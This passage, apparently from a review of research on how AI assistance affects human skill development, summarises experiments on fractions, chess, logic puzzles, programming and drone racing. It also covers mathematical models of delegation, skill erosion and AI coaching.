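where π_helped is the person's policy after a period with the assistant, π_unhelped is the policy they would have had after the same period without it, and π₀ is the assistant that does nothing. Nobody can observe both policies in the same person, so researchers assign people to the two conditions at random and compare the averages.

*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a drop in performance can be misleading. In the study, 189 people played a game of catching moving targets, much like the one Mayer and colleagues used, except that the assistant could only suggest where to click next. Some people saw suggestions throughout, some never, some only in the first eight minutes and some only in the last eight.

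Scores fell significantly when the suggestions disappeared halfway through. But these players did about as well in the second half as those who had never seen a suggestion, which suggests that they had not become dependent. They also did somewhat better than complete beginners, though that difference fell just short of significance, so they had probably learned from playing even while they had help.

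### Fractions and reading

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

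The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. While the assistant was available, people who had it got nearly every fraction problem right, according to the charts described in The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*. These are the results for the last three problems, when nobody had help:

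| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Correct, after using the assistant | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Correct, never had it | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using the assistant | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had it | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Gap in scores, in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

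The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. In the worst case, if everyone excluded had scored zero on the last three problems, including them would have eliminated the gap, with averages of 54% in the control group and 55% in the assistant group.

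The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and using those to decide whom to exclude. It lost 41 people from each group. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost a sidebar before the test. The gap shrank to 6 points but was still significant, and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions.

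Skipped problems count as wrong, so giving up accounts for part of the difference in scores, but not all of it. People who had used the assistant were also right less often than the control groups on the problems they attempted (71% vs. 83% in the first experiment, 79% vs. 83% in the second and 83% vs. 90% in the third). The evidence on giving up is less consistent than the evidence on scores, since the difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

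Participants received about $3 however well they did. According to a comment on a blog post by Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, someone who has just had a dozen problems solved for them has little reason to start thinking for no extra money. Both groups received the same flat pay, so pay alone doesn't explain the difference between them, but the test may have measured willingness to work as well as skill. A bonus for correct answers on the last three problems would have helped separate the two.

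The test also came immediately after the help ended. Dependence, as defined earlier, is a lasting state, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last a few hours.

### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Correct on the test | Skipped | Change in score since the easy problems |
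|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The losses are concentrated among people who asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with, so the result doesn't establish that answers are harmful or that hints are harmless. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three easy problems, but performance on those is weak evidence of who will persist with a hard one.

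The 37 people who didn't use the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both groups worked alone. The assistant can hardly have taught them anything, so the difference presumably comes from what sort of person ignores an available answer. It is as large as the gap between the people who asked for answers and the control group, so this kind of self-selection could matter a lot to the results.

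The random assignment therefore supports only the overall difference of 6 points. To learn what hints do, researchers would have to assign them at random. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics came closer to this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the experiment involved roughly 1,000 students, and that those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who never had access. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the assistant built to guide students through the work partly reduced the harm. Because the researchers decided what kind of help the students could get, this is better evidence that the kind of help matters.

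### A button that reveals the best chess move

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani studied help over a much longer period, recruiting 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them 18 or younger, for 12 weeks of training games against a computer. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but had to find the move themselves. Afterwards they learned whether they had found it and, if not, what it was. Players in one of the two conditions also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

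INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that in tests without help, players who had trained with only the alerts improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, and players who had trained with the button improved by 30%. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by week 12, or once every three to four moves according to Knowledge at Wharton. The gap in performance remained in tests several weeks after the training ended.

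During training, however, players with the button did better at first, and those without it caught up only gradually. For most of the programme, a club that judged the two versions by training scores would have picked the wrong one.

The players with the button knew it was bad for them. Many said that pressing it made their games less satisfying, and Glessmer notes that 40% chose no tips at all when asked what kind of training they would want in future. The button did less harm to players who already spent more hours a week on chess, but it harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones.

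Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, a drop that accounts for a little under half of the gap. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game. The researchers found that the harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, while help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. But as with hints and answers, the players chose when to ask, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than that for the overall gap.

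The two groups differed in the kind of help they received as well as in who controlled it, though the experiment is often described as a test of control. Only players with the button could see the best move before making their own. If a third group saw the best moves at times set by the platform, the results would show whether the harm came from controlling the help or from seeing the answers.

Both groups had an assistant, so the study is also not quite a test of dependence. Glessmer reports that both improved more than club members who didn't take part and never used the platform. If that comparison is sound, the players with the button learned less than they could have but were still better off than with no assistant. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to the group that stayed out, and people who signed up for 12 weeks of extra training may have been more motivated from the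 start.

### Logic puzzles with help at a price

Unlike the chess and fraction experiments, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied help that lowered a participant's score. In each puzzle, its 132 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help once per puzzle, and then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, or 0.8 if the participant had asked for help. The researchers decided at random whether a request would reveal the position of one object or three, or whether no help would be available.

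Revealing three objects made people faster while they had the help, and afterwards they did as well on average as people who had never had it. Revealing one object didn't improve performance while the help was available, and afterwards that group placed fewer objects correctly per minute. The researchers call this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.08. One explanation they offer is that the single position was sometimes already obvious from the clues, so asking for it interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier.

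The more informative help may have had opposite effects on stronger and weaker performers, which the average would hide. Among people who started above the median, those who had been able to see three positions went on to place 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for those who had no help. Among people who started below the median, the rates were 2.63 with help and 3.36 without. The weaker group asked for help more often and sooner.

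The researchers also matched each person who used the assistant with someone who had performed similarly at the start and never asked for help. The 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while their matches took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. The 36 light users did about as well as their matches. These results fit the idea that only heavy use is harmful, but people matched on early performance could still differ in other ways. Someone who was getting tired, or who wasn't picking up the patterns in the puzzles, would probably ask for more help and also do worse later.

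A follow-up addressed this by randomising the price. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let people reveal as many positions as they liked, at either 0.1 or 0.18 points each:

| | No help | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Requests per person | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
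| Seconds per puzzle afterwards | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The improvements are in the order one would expect if help interfered with learning, but the difference between cheap help and no help would have a p-value of about 0.2 on an ordinary two-sided test. The clearest result is that people who had cheap help were slower afterwards, though no less accurate. The conditions also differed less than they seem to, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

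Both studies support the warning about assisted scores. When Wu, Belem and colleagues used people's middle-phase performance to predict their final performance, they overestimated those who had used help and underestimated those who hadn't. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which used a game scored in discs, people who scored higher with an AI assistant tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). On average, though, people who had used the assistant did about as well alone as people who hadn't.

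### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people learning something they would use at work. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant, and the other half used only documentation and web searches. Everyone then took a quiz.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it, or 0.74 standard deviations, according to Engineer's Codex. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The median time was about 19.5 minutes with the assistant and 23 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect on scores is quite uncertain.

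The programmers who used the assistant failed to gain a skill that the others gained, but they didn't lose any they already had. For an employer who needs someone to check the assistant's code, a skill never learned is much the same as one lost, but the experiment isn't evidence that experienced programmers forget what they know. Anthropic reports that people who asked the assistant for explanations learned more. The fraction experiment found the same pattern, and in both experiments these people had chosen to ask rather than being assigned to.

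### Why the results differ

The last column of the table gives each experiment's result after the help ended, compared with people who had no help unless noted otherwise.

| Study | Task | Time with help | Kind of help | Who decided when | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, reading | Under 15 minutes | Complete answers | The person | Worse |
| Karny and colleagues | Catching targets | 8 minutes | Where to click next | The assistant | No clear difference |
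| Wu, Yao and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 20 minutes | One or three positions, at a price | The person | Possibly worse with one, no clear difference with three |
| Wu, Belem and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 20 minutes | Any number of positions, at a price | The person | Slower after cheap help |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new library | About 20 minutes | Code or explanations | The person | Worse |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Chess | 12 weeks | The best move | The person | Worse than with alerts only |

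Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. With 48 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.57 standard deviations. All three of Liu and colleagues' effects were smaller than that, so Karny and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the same size. Their result suggests there was no large harm, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

A more interesting explanation may be that the help replaced more of the work in some studies than in others. Someone who types "answer?" doesn't practise fractions at all, but a player who sees where to click next still has to steer, judge speeds and react in time. Karny and colleagues' players caught only 70–80% of the targets the assistant suggested, and they kept practising most of what the later test required. In the logic puzzles, a person who knows where three objects go still has to place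 the other three. This would also explain why chess players learned more from an alert, which left them to find the move, than from a button that showed it to them.

Control over when help appears explains less by itself. Karny and colleagues' players had no control over the suggestions, which is consistent with the idea that rationed help is safer, but the suggestions were always on screen, so they were hardly rationed. Control probably matters most when the person can get a complete answer for free. Charging for help seems to reduce how often people ask, which may be why the effects in the logic puzzles were small. An experiment could separate these explanations by using one task and randomly varying whether the help is a hint or an answer and whether the person or the system decides when it appears.

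The tests also measured different things. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study could skip a problem, so their scores include giving up, but players in the target game did not have that option. If help mainly makes people less willing to persist, only a test that lets them stop would show the full effect.

Of the experiments in the table, only the chess study lasted longer than a single session. A few others tested people later. In an experiment by Barcaui, reported by ScienceAlert, 120 university students worked on an assignment with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.85.

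The longest follow-up, which was not randomised, covered about 26,000 students. The Decoder reports that six months after they first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% while their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, far longer than any experiment described here lasted. But the students self-reported when they had started using AI, and the analysis assumes that without it their scores would have changed in the same way as those of students who hadn't started yet. That assumption would fail if students turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

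## Models in which help changes the person's skill

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, so they are a poor guide to the effects of years of delegation. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what could happen over longer periods. The basic assistance game keeps skill fixed, but it can be extended by making skill part of the state, along with things like what is on the kitchen counter. The transition rule then specifies how skill rises with practice and declines when the person delegates. How well the person performs alone therefore depends on how much they have delegated so far, and delegating today can change which choice is best tomorrow.

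### Ten rounds with an assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. A person has one task per round. If they do it themselves, they score s, their current skill. If they delegate it, the assistant scores 0.7. Their skill then changes:

practise: s → s + 0.1(1 − s)

delegate: s → 0.95s

Practice closes a tenth of the gap between the person's skill and a perfect 1, while delegation reduces their skill by a twentieth. Suppose they always choose the option that scores higher in the current round, so they delegate whenever their skill s is below 0.7. The last row shows what would happen if they ignored that rule.

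| Starting skill | Choice each round | Skill after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Practise | 0.74 | 0.90 | 8.11 |
| 0.69 | Delegate | 0.66 | 0.41 | 7.00 |
| 0.69 | Practise anyway | 0.72 | 0.89 | 7.98 |

Two people whose skill differs by 0.02 at the start differ by almost 0.5 at the end. Practising once at 0.69 would have lowered the payoff by 0.01 and raised the person's skill to 0.72, after which practice would also have been the right choice under the one-round rule. The loss comes entirely from looking only one round ahead. Neither player gains from it, and their interests do not conflict.

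The threshold is lower when the person plans over more rounds. With ten rounds to go, practising throughout earns more than delegating throughout for anyone whose starting skill is above about 0.54. Someone who starts at 0.3 would need 21 rounds for practice to earn more, so they should delegate if the job lasts only ten.

The person who delegates scores 0.7 every round while their skill falls, so the scores don't show the decline. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the assistant off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. For the person who starts at 0.69 and delegates, this gives about −0.028 per round. The measure would miss someone whose skill improves, but less than it would have without the assistant.

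### When reliance is a habit

Real people rarely switch between delegating everything and delegating nothing. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates a share p of their tasks and adjusts that share gradually. With s for the person's skill and a for the assistant's, the equations are

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

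In the first bracket, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what the person learns from the tasks they do, and Δps is what they forget by delegating the others. The second bracket compares the person's squared error with the assistant's, so reliance grows whenever the assistant's is smaller. Δ sets how fast the person forgets, and κ sets how fast reliance changes. The factors outside the brackets keep s and p between 0 and 1.

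If p never changed, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegated half their tasks would end up with a skill of 1/3. Once p responds to performance, there are only two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a balance point where the person is exactly as good as the assistant and

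p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

Almost any small disturbance pushes the person away from this point. A threshold curve through the point gives the most that someone at each skill level can delegate without ending up at zero. The curve never falls as skill rises, so beginners are the most vulnerable. A person who is better than the assistant can still lose their skill if they start with a strong enough habit of delegating, because their skill may drop below the assistant's before the habit fades.

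A better assistant lowers the curve. Suppose Δ = 2 and someone with a skill of 0.5 delegates 20% of their tasks. If the assistant's skill is also 0.5, the limit is a third, so they will recover full skill. If the assistant's skill is 0.8, the balance point is 11%, and the limit for someone less skilled than the assistant can't be higher than that. At 20%, this person is over the limit and will end up delegating everything.

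Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out worse than the assistant gains from delegating at first, but later does worse than they would have without the assistant. This happens even to people who end up fully skilled, though for them the gap eventually closes.

These results depend on the assumptions that the person responds only to current performance, that they learn nothing from delegated work, and that practice alone eventually makes anyone perfect. The third assumption matters most for the long-run loss because it guarantees that working alone will eventually beat any imperfect assistant, which is doubtful for many tasks. Huang and Vishnoi relax the second assumption. If people learn from the assistant's answers half as strongly as they forget, full delegation leaves them with a third of the assistant's skill instead of none, but the two stable outcomes remain.

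One remedy is to add a penalty for delegating, such as an extra step before the assistant answers. In the model, a penalty of 0.21 makes an assistant with a skill of 0.8 exactly as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, which would put the person in the example back in the safe range.

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, but they explain how one could, using made-up figures for four periods. Researchers would have to give people randomly chosen tasks to do without the assistant, because the tasks people choose to do themselves may be the ones they find easy. If the model is right, delaying access to the assistant should move some people from the low-skill outcome to the high-skill one.

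### Why a whole profession might not go back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) applies nearly the same rule for skill as the ten-round example to a population in which people tend to copy more successful colleagues. The value of working alone equals the person's skill, while working with AI has the same value, b, for everyone.

A population of experts, each with a skill of 1, takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone relies on it, they go back only if b falls below a much lower threshold, which is 0.32 in one case and 0.49 if skills change twice as fast. If everyone switched when b was 1.1 and b then fell to 0.6, they would keep using AI, although they had each produced 1 as experts. Lambiotte suggests that a period of low prices could have this effect.

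The model assumes that people copy whoever is doing well without asking whether they could do the same. Someone who copies an expert gets only what their own faded skill can produce. The first person to give up AI has almost no skill left, so few colleagues copy this person before the skill returns, and the person may go back to using AI before then. The threshold for returning to work without AI therefore depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. These results come from theory and simulations and have not been tested against real workplaces.

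### When a better assistant lowers output

In the models so far, people choose between doing a task and delegating it. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), they choose how much effort to put in alongside the assistant. In the simplest version, the input to a task is effort + skill + assistance. Each extra unit of input adds less value, so people stop adding effort when more isn't worth the trouble. Effort also makes people more likely to move up a skill level, while skill decays at a constant rate.

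The following numbers are invented to fit that model. The first unit of input produces 1 and each further unit produces 0.9. Each unit of effort reduces a person's payoff by 0.95, so people add effort until the total input reaches 1 and then stop. Skill is either 0 or 2. Unskilled people become skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and skilled people lose their skill at a rate of 1.

| | No assistance | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
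|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of an unskilled person | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run share who are skilled | 52% | 38% | 9% | 9% |
| Output of an unskilled person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Output of a skilled person | 1.9 | 2.35 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Average output | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.16 | 2.06 |
| Average output minus effort | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 2.06 |

Better assistance never reduces output at a given skill level. But average output falls from 1.51 to 1.16 when assistance rises from 0.5 to 1, because far fewer people are skilled. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Average output rises again once the assistant is good enough to make up for the lost skill.

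In the last row, with assistance at 1, people produce less than they would with no assistant, but the effort they save leaves them better off overall. They would have been even better off with the weaker assistant.

Output falls in this way only if skill decays fast enough and learning depends strongly enough on effort. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with advanced or newly learned skills, such as using an unfamiliar Python library, than with basic ones that people hardly forget. They prove that the fall can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

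A better assistant can also lower output when skill is fixed, if the assistant is unreliable and people must decide on their effort before seeing its answer. Suppose doing the work guarantees an output of 1 but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 of output, while relying on the assistant produces 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. If it works 75% of the time, the person does the work, since 1 minus 0.2 is more than 0.75. If it improves to 85%, the person relies on it instead, and average output drops from 1 to 0.85.

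When both mechanisms operate and skilled people are better at noticing failures, people can gather over time at the top and bottom of the skill range, with fewer in the middle. Suppose the assistant fails one time in ten, and effort is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 20%. Someone who can't recognise a failure never makes an effort, because 10% is below that threshold, while someone who always recognises one makes an effort one time in ten and so keeps some practice.

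The main results assume that people ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. The fall in output does not depend on this assumption, unlike the loss in the ten-round example. In an extension with two skill levels, fully rational people who plan ahead make more effort while they are unskilled, but a better assistant can still lower their output. They care about effort as well as output, so they may accept some loss of skill. Aouad and colleagues discuss published experiments but do not fit the model to data.

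### Many people who can check the answers

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who could solve each task alone, accept the assistant's answer, or check it first. They chose by the noisily rational formula with β = 10. They learned how good the assistant was by checking its answers, and formed a weaker and overly optimistic impression when they accepted an answer unchecked.

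People can also influence each other. The value of accepting an unchecked answer is

trust − cost of use + k × (share of neighbours who accepted unchecked answers last time)

On hard tasks with a poor assistant, raising the strength of social influence, k, from 0 to 0.6 reduced checking from 29% of decisions to 0.2%. The average score lost on unchecked answers rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When people only shared their experiences of the assistant, their trust (the score they expected from it) became more similar, but their overall reliance on it did not change.

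With k at 0.3, people checked only 4% of the time. Making checking easier raised this to 12%, and weakening the social influence raised it to 17%. When people could see their neighbours checking, everyone ended up checking. That comparison favours visibility, though, because Biswas made seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing them accept. When seeing others check had a weaker influence, checking recovered only partially.

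Biswas's model describes overreliance rather than dependence, because trust changes but ability stays fixed. In the simulations, people end up behaving alike whether they start with high or low trust, so there is no path dependence either. Biswas checked that the model reproduces some known patterns, such as people losing trust after seeing an AI make mistakes, but did not calibrate it to data.

### When dependence is a reasonable choice

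Letting a skill fade isn't always a mistake. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper mostly about the dangers of relying on AI, accepts that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. If an assistant is reliable, always available and better than the person could become, that person can put the effort of maintaining the skill into something else.

The ten-round example doesn't meet those conditions, because the person could become much better than the assistant. Suppose instead that the assistant always scores 1 and the person starts at 0.8. The person has the assistant for ten rounds and then, with probability q, loses it for the next ten. Practice and delegation change the person's skill as before.

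| | Practise for the first ten rounds | Delegate for the first ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Score in those rounds | 8.70 | 10 |
| Skill afterwards | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Next ten rounds with the assistant | 10 | 10 |
| Next ten rounds alone | 9.55 | 6.61 |

Delegating gains 1.30 at first and loses 2.94 if the assistant disappears. Of these two plans, practising is therefore better only if

q > 1.30/2.94 ≈ 0.44

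In this model, a person who expects to keep the assistant does better by letting the skill fade. Even if losing the assistant meant working alone for good, practising would be better only if q were above 29%, because a person who had lost the skill would relearn it, and the gap would shrink by a tenth each round. If each of the ten rounds without the assistant counts ten times as much as other rounds, as it might for a pilot whose autopilot has failed, practising is better if q is above about 4%. The calculation also assumes that only skill fades. If delegation also makes people give up sooner, as Liu and colleagues found in some of their experiments, losing the assistant would hurt more and relearning might take longer.

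In this example, the person's skill helps only when the assistant isn't working. A simulation by Di Santi and Florida illustrates the same limitation. Preventing all loss of skill was not enough to make the person and the assistant together outperform the better of the two alone. They could do so only when the person's skill could improve the assisted work.

Dependence can be rational even when skill does matter every day. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use erodes a worker's skill and chooses the share of work, u, that uses it. In the simplest case, output is

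s + αu − γu²

where α is the gain from AI and γ makes each further use less valuable. Skill starts at 1 and drifts towards 1 − u.

One of the paper's charts uses γ = 1, a learning and forgetting rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.1. With these values and α = 1, the best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then slowly falls to 0.98, below its starting level. The discounted total is still higher than without AI, at 10.16 compared with 10, because the gains come first. The same pattern occurs for any α between 0.75 and 1.25. With a discount rate of 0.01, the range narrows to between about 0.97 and 1.03, so a more patient decision-maker accepts a long-run loss in far fewer cases.

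The argument assumes that the person who makes the choice also bears the loss. Suppose a manager with a discount rate of 0.1 sets u, while the worker expects a long career and has a discount rate of 0.02. To the worker, the manager's choice is worth 49.6, compared with 50 if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It can also arise when both have the same discount rate, if the manager ignores the value the worker's skill would have had in another job.

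## The coaching game: rewarding the assistant for what the person can do alone

If help changes a person's skill, designers can reward the assistant for that change. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the Human-AI Coaching Game, in which the assistant is rewarded only for how well the person would do without it. They used the game to train a coach for drone pilots. People who flew with this coach improved more than people who flew with either of two other assistants, but the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance.

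### Two players with different rewards

A coach has to choose between helping the person through a difficult moment and letting them struggle. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) notes that education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. In the coaching game, the person's reward is the score they get with help. The coach's reward is the score the person could expect if the help stopped now, which Wang and colleagues call the value of independence:

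VoI(s, k) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | no more help]

Here s is the physical state, such as the drone's position and speed, and k is the person's skill, from 0 (beginner) to 1 (expert). The Rs are the task rewards the person would earn from this point on if they chose every action themselves. This is independent performance, J(π_H, π₀), measured from the person's current state and skill. Unlike empowerment, it falls when someone forgets how to use an option they still have.

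Suppose a pilot has a 95% chance of passing the next gate with help and a 30% chance alone. If each gate is worth 1, then counting only this gate, the pilot's expected reward is 0.95 and the coach's is 0.3. If the coach helps less for a few laps and the pilot's chance alone rises to 50%, the coach's expected reward rises by 0.2, although the pilot scores less during those laps.

The coach can't see k, so it keeps a belief about its value, much as the assistant in the basic game does about the person's goal.

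### Mixing two sets of commands

The coach helps through shared control, in which a person and a program steer at the same time. The drone carries out a blend of their commands:

a = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × person's command

The expert is a separate program that already flies well, and the coach only chooses λ for each control. At λ = 0 the person flies alone, and at λ = 1 the expert takes over. If the person turns at 20 degrees per second where the expert would turn at 60, λ = 0.25 produces a turn rate of 30.

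Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated people who follow the noisily rational formula. Their β rises with skill k, so beginners act almost at random and skilled pilots usually choose the best action. After a success, a simulated person's skill rises with probability u_S and falls with probability d_S, while after a failure it rises with probability u_F and never falls. Beginners learn most from success, skilled pilots learn most from failure, and skill becomes harder to lose as it grows. Wang and colleagues assumed these trends rather than measuring them, but they varied the exact rates so that the coach would train with many kinds of learner.

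If the person succeeds with probability p, the chance that their skill rises is

p × u_S + (1 − p) × u_F

The table applies this to two people with invented rates.

| | u_S | u_F | Succeeds alone | Succeeds with help | Skill rises alone | Skill rises with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 90% | 14% | 28% |
| Skilled pilot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60% | 95% | 18% | 11% |

The coach should therefore help the beginner and let the skilled pilot make mistakes.

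The model treats success with help the same as success alone. If failure means a crash, a gate that the expert steered someone through counts the same as one the person passed alone. That seems to give help too much credit. In the fraction experiment, people got nearly every problem right with the assistant but did worse afterwards.

### Why the coach trains on gains in skill

Computing the value of independence takes a lot of processing, because at every step the computer would have to simulate the person finishing the flight alone. Wang and colleagues replace it with the change in skill since the previous step, k_t − k_{t−1}, which the simulation provides exactly. If the coach let someone's skill drop from 0.5 to 0.4 and then restored it, its total reward would be −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so unlike the vacuum robot, it gains nothing by undoing its own work.

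Wang and colleagues support the replacement with a proposition comparing two coaches. If the first coach is at least as likely as the second to raise the person's skill at every level, it also does at least as well on the value of independence, averaged over a fixed set of starting states. The proposition assumes that more skilled people do at least as well alone, on average, which is hard to dispute.

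The proof also assumes that skill never falls, although it can fall in the simulation used for training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that further conditions could extend the result. Without those conditions, the result can fail. Suppose one coach raises skill 30% of the time and lowers it 30% of the time, while another raises it 20% of the time and never lowers it. The first is more likely to raise skill, but people would end up more skilled with the second. The training reward subtracts losses, so the gap is more in the proof than in the method, but the proof still omits the loss of skill that makes a coaching game worthwhile.

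Each training episode ends as soon as the person's skill level changes, so the coach learns to raise that level by one step but not to plan a whole course of lessons.

### Forty minutes of drone racing

Wang and colleagues tested the coach with 33 people, who flew a simulated drone around a figure-of-eight course with 12 gates. Most had never flown a drone. (The reported percentages for experience fit 36 people better than 33, so three may have dropped out.) Everyone flew two laps alone, then 15 laps over about 40 minutes with one of three assistants, then two more laps alone. The first assistant was the new coach, the second gave help that faded on a fixed schedule, and the third changed the person's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken and visual hints.

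| Change from before to after | New coach | Fixed fading | Minimal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −6.2% (p = 0.62) |
| Failures per lap | −3.52 (p < 0.001) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

A failure meant colliding or taking too long to reach a gate. The p-values come from tests of whether each group improved, not whether one group improved more than another. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. The differences favoured the new coach and were sizeable, at 0.60 to 0.76 standard deviations. But the results are inconclusive, because a study with 11 people per group has only about a 30% chance of detecting effects like these.

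No group practised without any assistant, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching and how much from flying 15 laps.

Even when people flew "alone", a program still handled the drone's thrust and pitch. Learning all four controls in 40 minutes would have been too hard, so people only steered, and the final laps measured only how well they could do that.

The coach did behave as intended. It gave a beginner more help than a more skilled pilot, and its help varied sharply around the gates, where mistakes matter most. People who flew with it were also less likely to say their coach intervened too much.

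### Steering people to where help makes a difference

A coach can also influence which situations the person practises. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, give each situation a score for how much the person could learn there:

L(s) = expected task reward from s with help − expected task reward from s without help

The scoring idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. An easy bend gets a low score because the driver takes it well with or without help. A skid that the driver can't recover from even with help also gets a low score. The scores are then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

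The assistant considers several possible paths and chooses the one with the highest value of

0.5 × average L along the path + 0.5 × task reward

It also gives less help where there is more to learn, by multiplying the usual level of help by 1 − L. If the usual level is 0.8 and L is 0.75, the assistant's share of control drops to 0.2.

L measures how much help matters now, which may differ from how much the person would learn. If the expert can rescue a driver from almost anything, the situations the driver is least able to handle will have the highest L, and the assistant will reduce its help in those situations. Including the task reward in the choice of path should limit this problem but doesn't remove it.

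Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people in a driving simulator, with 30 racing and 30 learning to parallel park. Each task had three groups of ten. One used the new method, one used ordinary blending with the assistant's share fixed at 0.8, and one practised without help. The racers did two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. The table compares the new method with the other two.

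| Racing | Compared with ordinary blending | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
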